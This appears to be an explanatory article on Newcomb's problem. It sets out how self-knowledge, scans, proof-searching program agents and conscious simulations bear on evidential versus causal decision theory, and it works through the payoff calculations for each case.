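# Self-knowledge and prediction in Newcomb's problem with scanned or simulated agents

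## What is Newcomb's problem, and what may the agent know about the predictor?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a good record forecasts the choice and sets up the opaque box, putting the million inside if it expects one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

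| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a Princeton friend of both men, and he published the first paper on it in 1969. Martin Gardner presented it to the readers of *Scientific American* in July 1973 and received so many letters that he asked Nozick to go through them. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) gives Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters. Of these, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 13 writers thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of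 cheating, and four denied that such a predictor could exist. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, writes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

### The two calculations

The case for one box usually rests on evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one performs it. To calculate this, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), one lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the value of the act in each state by the probability of that state *given that the agent performs the act*, and adds up the results.

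Write R for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the choice, and suppose it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Then:

- Value of one box = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0
- Value of both boxes = (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9 the opaque box alone is worth $900,000 and the pair is worth $101,000. One box comes out ahead whenever

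R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000,

which rearranges to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. That is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is so low because the big prize is a thousand times the small one, though the ratio matters less than one might expect: if the big prize were only ten times the small one, an accuracy above 0.55 would still be enough.

Many of Gardner's correspondents found the same cutoff and thought it settled the puzzle. Nozick, however, presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and that opinions would divide only when the predictor was almost certain to be right. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people. An evidential reasoner would still take one box at 60%, because its expected value is $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both.

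Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and no choice made now reaches back to change that. So let p be the agent's probability that the million is in there, with no conditioning on what the agent is about to do:

- Value of one box = p × $1,000,000
- Value of both boxes = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

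The difference is $1,000 in favour of both boxes, whatever the value of p. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates because it does better in every state of the world, so the agent need not work out how likely each state is. The predictor's accuracy, R, is irrelevant to the argument and appears in neither line. A predictor that is right 99.99% of the time may give the agent good reason to expect an empty box once it decides to take both, but taking both still yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever that box contains. Nozick illustrated this by imagining a friend who stands behind the boxes and can see into the open back of the opaque one, but may not speak. The agent knows that the friend hopes it will take both, whether the opaque box holds a million dollars or nothing.

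*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) uses the notation of causal statistics to contrast evidential and causal reasoning. An evidential reasoner picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility U among agents who in fact do a. A causal reasoner picks the act that maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a without changing anything that is not a consequence of it. In the standard Newcomb problem, the prediction is not a consequence of the act. The two reasoners disagree only because the evidential formula lets the prediction vary with the act, while the causal formula holds it fixed.

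Nozick gave an example in which almost everybody thinks it is right to ignore a correlation of this kind. A man doesn't know whether S or T is his father. S carried a gene for a fatal disease that strikes in one's thirties, and the same gene brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers graduate school. If he chooses it, that is evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice can't change who his father is. He took the case to show that dominance can hold even where acts and states are correlated, provided that the acts don't influence the states.

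He was careful not to claim that this settles Newcomb's problem, because the clear case may lack the very feature that makes the hard case hard. One-boxers also have a strong reply, which is that people who take one box mostly leave rich, while people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. Two-boxers accept this and expect to find the opaque box empty, but they still think it best to take both.

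### Three ways to predict a choice

Both calculations use only the predictor's accuracy, R, and ignore how the predictor works. That is enough for the causal argument in its ordinary form, but the evidential argument needs more. An outside observer could calculate R from the frequency of correct predictions in past rounds, whereas the agent has to use its own probabilities, given everything it knows, including what it knows about itself. The agent's probabilities match R only if nothing it knows about itself changes its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given its choice. This can be called the independence condition. An agent facing a predictor with 90% accuracy might suspect, because of an odd upbringing or an unusual train of thought, that it is among the 10% of people the predictor gets wrong. Neal points out that this suspicion is harder to maintain when the accuracy is 99.99%.

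Whether the condition holds depends a good deal on how the predictor works.

The predictor can forecast a person's choice from how often people in the same group, such as those with the same education or place of birth, take one box. This needs no exotic technology. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts each group's majority choice, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 14% or so of the larger one, it is right about 77% of both, far above 50.05%.

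The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a version of Newcomb's problem in 1992, with around a dollar at stake. They told 40 participants that a computer program with considerable past success had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took the single box. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on those earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because they chose it after seeing the same 40 people's answers.

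Here, an agent could learn which group it belongs to and how the predictor treats that group. In Neal's example, an agent that knew it was in the larger group, and knew the predictor's rule, would put the chance of a full box at about 14% whatever it chose. An agent that didn't know its group could still believe that the prediction matches its choice with probability 0.77. Such ignorance is much easier to imagine if the groups are based on brain volume or gene variants than if they are based on age or height.

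**From a scan of the individual.** Nozick suggested in Gardner's column that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and measures the state of people's brains before forecasting what they will do. A scan here is a measurement from which the predictor infers the choice without simulating the agent's deliberation. Somebody could show the agent the reading, or the agent might notice part of what the scan detected through introspection. If the alien's theory relies on a person's first inclination, an agent that felt strongly inclined to take both boxes while in the scanner knows a good deal about the forecast. Introspection won't help if the theory relies on some pattern of connections between neurons.

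**From a simulation.** Before the real agent starts to think, the predictor measures the agent's brain and body in great detail and simulates the agent's deliberation on a computer, along with the room and the boxes. Whatever the simulated agent chooses becomes the prediction. This is far beyond present technology for human beings, and Neal suspects that some people's decisions depend on details too fine for any simulation to reproduce reliably. He thinks it would be easy to make a perfect copy of a program that runs on an ordinary digital computer in an artificial environment, but he regards that as a different problem from the standard one.

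Functionalism holds that a mind consists in what its states do, including how they respond to the world and to one another, and not in what they are made of. If that is right, an accurate enough simulation of a person is conscious. It remembers walking into the building and seems to itself to be standing in front of two boxes, wondering what to do. If its thoughts are just like the person's, neither of them can tell by introspection which one it is.

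Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which individual in the world one is, rather than about what the world contains. The agent may know that there is one real person, one simulation and one pair of real boxes, and still not know whether it is the person or the simulation. This matters especially for the causal argument, because a simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the box and helps to determine what goes in. Someone who rejects functionalism can reject this reasoning by holding that simulations have no experiences, in which case an agent that knows it is conscious knows that it is the real one.

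### Choosing a policy in advance

So far the agent has been choosing an act with the boxes already in front of it. We can also evaluate a policy, or way of choosing, from a standpoint before the problem begins, and treat the prediction as depending on that policy. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the best expected outcome from that standpoint.

In the standard problem the sums are the ones already done. A policy of one-boxing has an expected return of R × $1,000,000, a policy of two-boxing has $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, and one-boxing is the better policy above 0.5005. A policy of tossing a coin is a possibility too, but Nozick shut it out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects a random choice. (Neal finds this restriction unmotivated.)

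A causal decision theorist can accept that firmly deciding to take one box may well influence the forecast if the decision comes before the predictor has examined anyone. Several of Gardner's correspondents planned to do this if they got the chance, and some of them hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both boxes. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. The conflict arises once the predictor has made its forecast, because the causal argument then favours taking both boxes, even for an agent that would earlier have paid to become a one-boxer.

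The best policy can also differ from what EDT recommends. Suppose the second box is transparent too, and the agent sees the million before it chooses. Most defenders of both EDT and CDT agree that it should then take both boxes. But an agent choosing a policy before an accurate predictor examines it would do better to choose one of leaving the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. That remains the best policy even after seeing the million makes taking both boxes look like the better act.

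Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether self-locating uncertainty could lead a causal reasoner to do what the best policy prescribes, given suitable beliefs about which individual it is. They conclude that it could under certain conditions. They start from the possibility that the agent is inside a simulation run by the predictor, and they generalise this idea, in one approach without modelling the world as running simulations at all. Nozick's story of the alien graduate student, by contrast, mentions only measurements. Does what the agent knows about itself change which choice is right? And is that knowledge part of Newcomb's problem as stated, or does it create a different problem?

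## What happens if the agent learns what its scan shows, or works out the prediction?

Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the scan shows a certain state, G. Most people in state G take one box and most other people take both, so the predictor is right 90% of the time. The agent is certain that it is the real person, not a simulation. It sees its scan result before it chooses.

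If the reading is G, the million is in the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,001,000 by taking both. If the reading is anything else, it gets nothing or $1,000. CDT recommended both boxes all along. EDT now recommends them too, because the choice has stopped being evidence about the contents of the box:

Pr(full | one box & G) = Pr(full | both boxes & G) = 1.

So the evidential case for one-boxing needs an agent that doesn't know its own scan result. It doesn't need very much ignorance, though. Let x be the agent's probability that the box is full if it takes one box, and y the same probability if it takes both. EDT recommends one box when x × $1,000,000 is more than y × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which means when

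x − y > 0.001.

Before the agent learns anything, x is 0.9 and y is 0.1, so the gap is 0.8. Seeing the reading reduces the gap to zero, but hearing about it from someone else might not. Suppose a technician tells the agent that the scan showed G, and the technician is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent will make. By Bayes's theorem, x rises to about 0.999 and y to about 0.917. One box is then worth roughly $998,900 and both are worth $917,700. EDT still recommends taking one box, even though the agent is more than 91% sure of the million whatever it does. The technician would have to be right about 99.99% of the time for EDT to recommend taking both.

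### The independence condition

Neal states the independence condition formally. Write C for the event that the prediction is correct, A₁ and A₂ for taking one box and taking both, and B for everything the agent knows that might bear on the matter, including private facts such as a headache or a half-formed inclination. Then the condition is

Pr(C | A₁ & B) = Pr(C | A₂ & B) = R,

where the probabilities are the agent's own. An agent that has seen the reading G violates this as thoroughly as anyone could. It knows that the predictor forecast one-boxing, so the first probability is 1 and the second is 0.

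But an agent can violate the condition and still have an evidential reason to take one box. In one of Neal's numerical examples, the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7, and the agent knows that it belongs to a group that makes up a fifth of the population. It also has fairly definite expectations about how people in each group choose. As a result, it believes the predictor is right about it with probability 0.769 if it takes one box and 0.287 if it takes both, rather than 0.7 in each case. The chance of a full box is then 76.9% after one-boxing and 71.3% after two-boxing, so the expected value of one-boxing under EDT is higher by about $55,000.

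Self-knowledge defeats the evidential argument only when it closes the gap between x and y, so it isn't enough to point out that real people know odd things about themselves.

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019) tell a story in which the agent has this kind of knowledge, although they mean it to favour one-boxing. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants on a game show. The first, a single working parent, takes one box because most people who do so win the million, and she wins it. The second is a graduate student in philosophy whose classmates have been scoffing at the first contestant. She tells the host that Cassandra's only question was about her studies. She then takes both boxes, reasoning that the money is either there or it isn't, and wins $1,000.

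Neal points out that the student could have worked out the prediction before she chose. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, and that Cassandra had no other evidence. So the opaque box is empty, and she can only choose between $1,000 and nothing. The 99% figure doesn't help her, because the one-boxers Cassandra predicts correctly are mostly people who gave a different answer in the interview. If she had taken one box, she would have been one of Cassandra's rare mistakes.

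Neal also tries to repair the story by making the student new to philosophy, after a career in military intelligence, and having her classmates keep quiet. She doesn't know what philosophy students do, so she may treat her own choice as evidence of it, and the evidential argument applies again. But she may wonder whether she is typical, since Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without knowing what a former intelligence officer will do.

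Hoefer and colleagues have an argument for one-boxing that goes beyond the vignette. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball has gone. They argue that a rational person's states of mind are coherent over time, and that this coherence links her choice to the prediction. This may be true where the predictor has examined those states of mind. But Cassandra asked only about an occupation, and the student would have given the same answer whichever choice she was going to make.

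An agent that plans to choose at random can also work out the prediction from its plan. In another of Neal's examples, half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee how the dice will fall, predicts one box for the first group and two for the second, and is right 80% of the time. A participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that its box is full. Before the dice are rolled, it still thinks the prediction has an 80% chance of being correct. But x and y are now both 1, so an evidential reasoner should ignore the dice and take both boxes.

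### The tickle defence

The agents in these cases needed little introspection. Some defenders of EDT think introspection would have the same effect in many more cases, an idea they developed for a medical problem much like Nozick's case of the son and the fatal gene.

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Susan knows all this and would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion. Almost everybody agrees that she should smoke. EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion and will get cancer, and she cares much more about avoiding cancer than about the pleasure of smoking.

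According to the tickle defence, the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Susan can feel the want, or "tickle", before she decides anything, and it has already given her the bad news. Whether she then lights up tells her nothing more. If T is the fact that she feels the tickle,

Pr(lesion | smokes & T) = Pr(lesion | refrains & T).

Statisticians would say that T screens off the act from the lesion. EDT then recommends smoking, and nobody has had to mention causes.

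The same reasoning applies to a predictor that relies on an inclination the agent can notice in itself. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, suspects that it applied to the volunteers in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, because they may have thought the computer had picked up their initial inclinations. If they did, they should have taken both boxes according to EDT, and they weren't facing a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think the volunteers believed this about the computer.

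In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells developed a more ambitious version of the defence. He argued that a rational agent's choice comes from its probabilities, its desires and a decision rule. A lesion or a gene might affect the probabilities and desires, but it can't affect a rational agent's rule, because what it is rational to do with a given set of probabilities and desires doesn't depend on anyone's genes. So if an agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its act gives it no further evidence about the common cause. Eells concluded that in Newcomb's problem, too, the act is independent of the prediction for rational participants who know their own beliefs and desires, so EDT agrees with CDT.

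Neal objects that the argument needs everyone involved to be rational in the strong sense of having made no mistakes about decision theory. Having a rational temperament and doing their best isn't enough. The long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that, whichever side is wrong, clever people make such mistakes and persist in them for decades. Besides, if every participant were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice, and predicting it would take no skill.

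Neal changes the lesion story to show what Eells leaves out. In his version, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer. The lesion affects how people reason. Those who have it tend to adopt something like CDT and smoke, while those without it tend to adopt something like EDT and refrain. Nobody has a telltale craving to notice, and each group thinks that its own reasoning is the rational kind. Deciding to smoke is bad news here, and the agent gets that news only by making the decision. Neal still thinks one should smoke. He asks us to imagine discovering that people who make what we regard as good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, and he doubts that anyone would then decide badly on purpose to protect their health.

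Ahmed considers a lesion of this sort absurd. He says any remotely realistic lesion must increase smoking even among people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them the same choice is rational under both decision theories. Neal grants this for the case Ahmed has in mind, but one can equally imagine a population in which everyone has heard of the correlation.

Oddly, as Neal remarks, Ahmed himself gives the best reply to the tickle defence, though in another context. In a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people must decide separately whether to take a small sum and so deprive the other of a much larger one. Suppose each thinks that they both deliberate by the same chancy process, and so will probably reach the same decision. One of them, Alice, may know her beliefs and desires when she starts, and her inclinations at any point along the way, but she can find out where the process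 will end only by deciding. Until then, either decision would be evidence about her partner's.

The same is true of a scan that detects brain features that govern how a long chain of reasoning comes out. The agent may know every thought it has had so far and still learn something about the box from its final choice. Ahmed's reply shows that ordinary self-knowledge can leave a gap between x and y, though it doesn't show that a scan could actually be that good. EDT needs a gap of only a tenth of a percentage point.

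### Is the result worth $500?

Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the usual arguments for taking one box and for taking both are incomplete. He argues that asking how the predictor makes its prediction leads to a better argument, which supports a form of causal decision theory. In his story, as Neal retells it, the predictor relies on a gene. People with one variant tend to take one box and find the million, while people with the other tend to take both and find the opaque box empty. The agent can have a genetic test before choosing, which is free in one version and costs $500 in another.

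Pollock thinks it uncontroversial that the agent should take both boxes once it knows its variant, whichever one it has. He says it should therefore take both boxes even without knowing, and that it would be foolish to pay $500 for a result that can't change what it does.

A causal reasoner will agree. For an evidential reasoner the value of the test depends on what buying it would indicate. Let g be the agent's probability that it has the one-box variant, given that it buys the test. If it buys the test and then takes both boxes, it can expect g × $1,000,000 + $1,000 − $500. If it stays ignorant and takes one box, it can expect R × $1,000,000. With R = 0.9:

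| What buying the test indicates | Buy the test, take both boxes | Stay ignorant, take one box |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and half of all people have each variant (g = 0.5) | $500,500 | $900,000 |
| That the agent is the sort of person who takes one box (g = 0.9) | $900,500 | $900,000 |

In the first case, the evidential reasoner would refuse even a free test, and would pay up to $399,000 to avoid hearing the result. In the second, it makes a $500 profit by buying the test. Neal seems to have something like the second case in mind. He says that in his altered lesion story, EDT would recommend paying a small sum to find out about the lesion and then smoking whatever the answer. He considers this clearly irrational, and extends the point to Newcomb's problem, provided that the agent is offered the test by rare luck and after the prediction. If tests were common, many people in the predictor's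 records would have known their variant when they chose, and the records would be a poor guide to people who don't know theirs.

Ahmed replies to Pollock that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because its act is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test. So one act can be rational before the test and another after it. Ahmed says it would beg the question against EDT to assume at the outset that this difference doesn't matter in practice, on the grounds that the agent has learned nothing new about what its acts cause.

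He is right that Pollock's step isn't neutral. It moves from "both boxes are better if I have the variant, and both are better if I don't" to "both are better". This inference can fail on EDT, because the average for one-boxing gives the full box a weight of 0.9, while the average for two-boxing gives it only 0.1. Two-boxing therefore has a much lower average, even though it pays $1,000 more on either variant. Anyone who already accepts EDT can reject the argument without contradiction. But they also have to accept the first row of the table, where the agent refuses a free and accurate report on the contents of a box it is about to open, because the report would lead it to do what it would then correctly think best. I suspect most people will find that harder to accept than the bare claim that one-boxers get rich, though it only counts against EDT and doesn't refute it.

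Pollock also says that if the two variants are equally common, well-informed people who take both boxes will receive $501,000 on average. Neal agrees with Pollock about the right choice but thinks these people are no longer in Newcomb's problem. He argues that if people who take both boxes for good reasons can expect the million half the time, the predictor is no good at predicting them.

Neal suspects that stories about a single gene mislead people. He prefers the example of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, food, relatives and reading. A predictor there is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using library records or bowling scores. Residents have only a vague idea of what connects their choices with the forecast. Neal argues that a resident who knew every connection should take both boxes, and so should also take both without knowing them. The town is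 more believable than the gene, but the inference is the same, so Ahmed's answer applies equally well.

### Agents that can compute the prediction

An agent that knew how the predictor worked and had enough computing power could run the predictor's procedure itself, so it wouldn't need a test or a technician to learn the prediction. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which this ability seems to harm the agent.

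The agent is a computer program. The predictor can't run it in full, but understands in general terms how it makes decisions and how much computing it can do. The agent, which is more powerful, can run the predictor's program from start to finish. Then:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. It treats the answer as a settled fact, with a probability of 1 whatever it does next. Both boxes therefore pay $1,000 more than one.
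3. The predictor can't repeat the agent's whole computation, but it can follow the first two steps. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent's run of the predictor's program duly shows an empty box. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A weaker program that couldn't carry out the first step might still treat the prediction as depending on its choice, take one box and get the million.

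Vladimir Slepnev modeled the problem formally. In a close variant, the predictor and the agent both search for proofs. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but searches only proofs up to a certain length. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms about whole numbers, and can search much longer proofs. It looks for a proof that one of its actions brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

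Since the predictor's search is finite, the agent can trace it line by line and prove how it ends. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both brings $1,000, so it still takes both. This argument is short and can be stated in ZFC, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent will two-box and leaves the box empty.

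If the axioms and search times are swapped, the predictor has Peano arithmetic and plenty of time, while the agent has ZFC and can read only short proofs. The agent can't trace the predictor's long search, but ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false, and the agent's own run is short enough for the predictor to trace. So the agent can quickly prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. It follows that taking one box brings $1,000,000. No action provably brings $1,001,000, so the agent takes one box, and the predictor, having traced the agent's run, has filled that box.

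The agent with less time to search gets a thousand times as much money. But the losing agent also has weaker axioms, so the comparison changes two things at once. The losing agent can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so it has no grounds within its own system for trusting the predictor, and one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. It is still uncomfortable that this agent can prove one-boxing would bring nothing and never finds a proof that it would bring the million.

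An agent that can run the predictor loses money when it uses the result as EDT and CDT both recommend, by taking both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this. The computing power alone doesn't lower the payoff. A program could have that power and still follow a rule of taking one box regardless, and if the predictor could establish that, it would fill the box. Taking one box is still the ex ante optimal policy, but an agent that has computed the prediction can follow it only by leaving behind $1,000 that it knows it could have, much as if both boxes were transparent.

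Some critics think the set-up is incoherent because it assumes that the predictor both does and does not predict correctly. We suppose that the predictor foresees two-boxing, but when we work out what the agent does, we suppose that the prediction would be the same whichever choice the agent made, so it would be wrong for one of them. Defenders reply that the predictor makes no mistake, since it forecasts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. The formal model supports this reply, because both programs run to completion and their outputs agree.

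The objection does identify the difficulty, which is that a deterministic program takes only one of its possible actions but has to suppose that it takes the others in order to compare them. Here the agent supposes that it takes one box while the forecast is still that it takes two. It could instead suppose that the forecast changes too, since the predictor would have been reasoning about a different program. Some readers go further and say that running the predictor should only make the agent more confident that the predictor will be right, which strengthens the case for taking one box. They argue that if the forecast is already fixed when the agent runs the predictor, then so is the agent's choice, and the question is what it should have decided earlier.

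Such a predictor's accuracy is also limited. An agent that computes the forecast could do the opposite, taking both boxes when the forecast is one box, and one box when the forecast is both. No forecast about an agent that does this is correct, whatever axioms the predictor uses. If a predictor has a good record against agents more powerful than itself, that is partly because they don't try to prove it wrong.

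## Why might causal decision theory take one box when the predictor runs a simulation?

An agent that has seen its scan result, or traced the predictor's search for proofs, knows at least that the predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before the agent had to choose. If the predictor runs a simulation, the agent may not know this. Suppose the agent accepts functionalism, knows that the predictor bases its forecast on exactly one simulation, and can't tell whether it is the real person or the simulation.

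Events then happen in this order:

1. The predictor scans the real agent.
2. It runs the simulation. The simulated agent hears that the predictor has already made its forecast, which is false, and chooses one box or both.
3. The predictor puts the million in the real box if the simulated agent chose one box, and otherwise leaves the box empty.
4. The real agent hears the same announcement, which is now true, and makes its own choice.

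If the agent is at step 4, its choice can't affect what is in the box, and the causal argument for taking both boxes still applies. If it is at step 2, its choice determines what the predictor does at step 3. A causal reasoner that doesn't know which step it is at has to weigh both possibilities.

### One chooser or two?

Philosophers had described such a predictor long before anyone drew this conclusion in print. In 1979 David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, wrote that one could predict whether he would take his thousand dollars by making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his situation and watching what it did. Neal finds it strange that people wrote this without noticing that they might not know whether they were the replica.

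Several people seem to have had this idea independently. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recalls writing a paper on it some twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, and a blogger called Count Iblis posted his own version a month later.

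Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He imagines a person whose resentment of the predictor reminds them of an equally patronising summer camp counsellor. The person counts 27 letters in some words connected with the counsellor, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson argues that a predictor that could foresee this could foresee anything else about the person, so it must be running a copy of them. Whether accurate prediction requires a copy is a separate question from what to do if there is one. If there is one, Aaronson advises opening only the first box. You can't tell that you are the original by pinching yourself, because the copy will do the same.

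Aaronson's blog post compares the person and the copy to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, which suggests a single person under two names. One decision would then determine both whether the box is filled and which boxes are taken. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) instead describes two entities that are in different places and choose at different times, but are "tethered together" and have common interests. If you are the simulated one, your decision can affect the predictor in the ordinary causal way.

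Cooper and colleagues treat the simulation argument as one about two choosers, in which the agent influences either its own physical act or the prediction, but never both. They contrast it with theories on which the agent chooses something more abstract, such as the logical fact of which choice it makes, and so influences both. Those theories also recommend taking one box, but they require a kind of influence that most causal decision theorists reject. The two-chooser argument requires only ordinary causal influence and an agent that doesn't know which chooser it is.

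Neal presented the argument in 2006 as a warning about thought experiments. He complained that people assume something fantastic and then reason as if the rest of the world were normal. If an almost infallible predictor succeeds by running conscious simulations, the agent can no longer take for granted that the box is already full or empty. This is easy to miss because we all predict one another every day, so assuming such a predictor seems harmless.

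Neal thought the possibility that the agent is the simulation also answered the argument from Nozick's friend, who stands behind the boxes and hopes the agent will take both. If the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there at all. If he is there and understands the situation, Neal says, he will advise taking one box. That seems right if the friend shares the agent's uncertainty, as he would if the predictor had simulated the whole room with him in it. A friend who knew that he and the agent were both real would still hope the agent took both boxes.

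### What each choice is worth

Neal did the calculation in 2026. The world can be in four states, depending on whether the agent is real or simulated and on what the other version chooses. All the payoffs in the table go to the real agent.

| State | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes | Gain from taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is real, simulation chose one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
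| Agent is real, simulation chose both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Agent is the simulation, real agent will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | +$1,000,000 |
| Agent is the simulation, real agent will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Neither choice dominates, because taking both boxes is better in the first two states and taking one is far better in the other two. The usual dominance argument compares the choices while holding the forecast fixed, which a causal reasoner can do only if it can't influence the forecast. The real agent can't influence it, but the simulated agent can, because the predictor uses the simulated agent's choice as the forecast.

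Without dominance, the agent has to weigh the states by their probabilities. Let s be its credence that it is the simulation. The gain from taking one box is −$1,000 in both states where the agent is real and $1,000,000 in both states where it is simulated, so the agent doesn't need to estimate what the other one will do:

Causal advantage of one box = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000.

If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either, this comes to

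0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student who hadn't come across earlier versions of the argument, also recommends taking one box. It adds the assumption that the other chooser (the real agent if you are the simulation, or the simulation if you are the real agent) is equally likely to take one box or both. The expected payoff is then $750,250 for taking one box and $250,750 for taking both. A different guess about the other chooser would change both totals but leave the gap at $499,500.

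Neal reaches this result another way. Since the agent is equally likely to be either chooser, he averages the payoffs for being real and being simulated, which leaves only two states. If the other chooser takes one box, the agent's average payoff is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $500,500 for taking both. If the other chooser takes both, the agent's average payoff is $500,500 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. One-boxing therefore dominates, by $499,500 in either state.

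The agent doesn't need to be anywhere near 50% sure that it is the simulation. CDT recommends one box when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which rearranges to s > 1/1001. An agent that put the odds at exactly a thousand to one in favour of being real would be indifferent, and any stronger suspicion would make one box the better choice. Philosophers disagree about how to set s in these cases, but the values they usually argue over are far above one in a thousand. As with the evidential threshold in the standard problem, the figure comes from the ratio of the prizes. If the big prize were only ten times the small one, the agent would need a credence above 1/11.

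Neal sets aside the possibility that everything might be simulated, with no real agent and no money at the end, though he thinks it would seriously worry a person who really was in this position. The agent could think this quite likely without changing its decision, because both choices would then pay nothing. It would still take one box as long as it thought the probability of being a simulation whose choice determines whether a real box is filled was more than a thousandth of the probability of being the real agent.

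### Why the evidential advantage is larger

EDT recommends one box here as well, but by a different margin. Neal assumes that the agent's choice is no evidence about whether it is real, so the credence stays at a half either way. He also assumes that the other chooser matches the agent with probability R, whichever of the two the agent is. Then, with the first bracket in each line for being real and the second for being simulated:

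- Value of one box = ½ × [R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0] + ½ × [R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000]
- Value of both boxes = ½ × [(1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000] + ½ × [(1 − R) × $0 + R × $1,000]

The terms in $1,001,000 cancel when we subtract the second line from the first, leaving

Evidential advantage of one box = $999,000 × R.

At R = 0.9 this is $899,100. With a nearly perfect predictor it is close to $999,000, which is twice the causal figure. (Strictly, Neal's assumptions all hold together only if participants are as likely to take one box as both, though the formula is a good approximation whenever R is close to 1.)

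CDT counts only the $499,500 that this one choice is expected to bring about. There are two choosers, so if both take one box instead of two, the real agent gains 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. An evidential reasoner also counts some of the other chooser's share, because its own choice is evidence of what the other does, and so it arrives at a higher figure than CDT.

We can separate the two parts. With the agent's own choice held fixed, it is worth $499,500 on average if the other chooser takes one box rather than both. The probability that the other chooser does so is R if the agent takes one box and 1 − R if it takes both. So the evidential advantage is

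$499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × R.

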